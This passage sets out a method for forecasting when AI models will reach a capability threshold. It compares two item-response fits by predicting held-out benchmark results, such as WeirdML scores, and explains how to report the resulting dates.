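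For each AI model released after the cut-off, the forecaster estimates its ability from its results on half of the items and predicts its results on the other half. This is a harder test than hiding random cells of the matrix, as most of the studies above did, because later AI models are usually stronger than any in the fit. The comparison should focus on the tasks that define the threshold, because a fit with good average predictions may still have the wrong slope there.

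Scores from a handful of new AI models may not be enough to decide between the two slopes. An AI model at 155.4 should score 69% on WeirdML if the slope is 0.08 and 81% if it is 0.145. With a noise level of 0.1, single scores have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so one result cannot distinguish the two predictions. The average of four independent results could, since the gap would then be about 2.6 standard errors. Several releases from one developer would provide weaker evidence because their results are less likely to be independent.

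The forecaster then refits both models to all the data, places the threshold on each scale, extends each trend, and reports both dates with their intervals. If the dates are a month or two apart, the Rasch date is easier to explain and check. If they are further apart and one model clearly predicted the later results better, the forecaster should give that model's date first and the other beside it. If neither model did, reporting both dates, such as "12 months with equal slopes, 21 with separate slopes", is more honest than averaging them. Anyone who must have safeguards ready in time should then plan for the earlier date.
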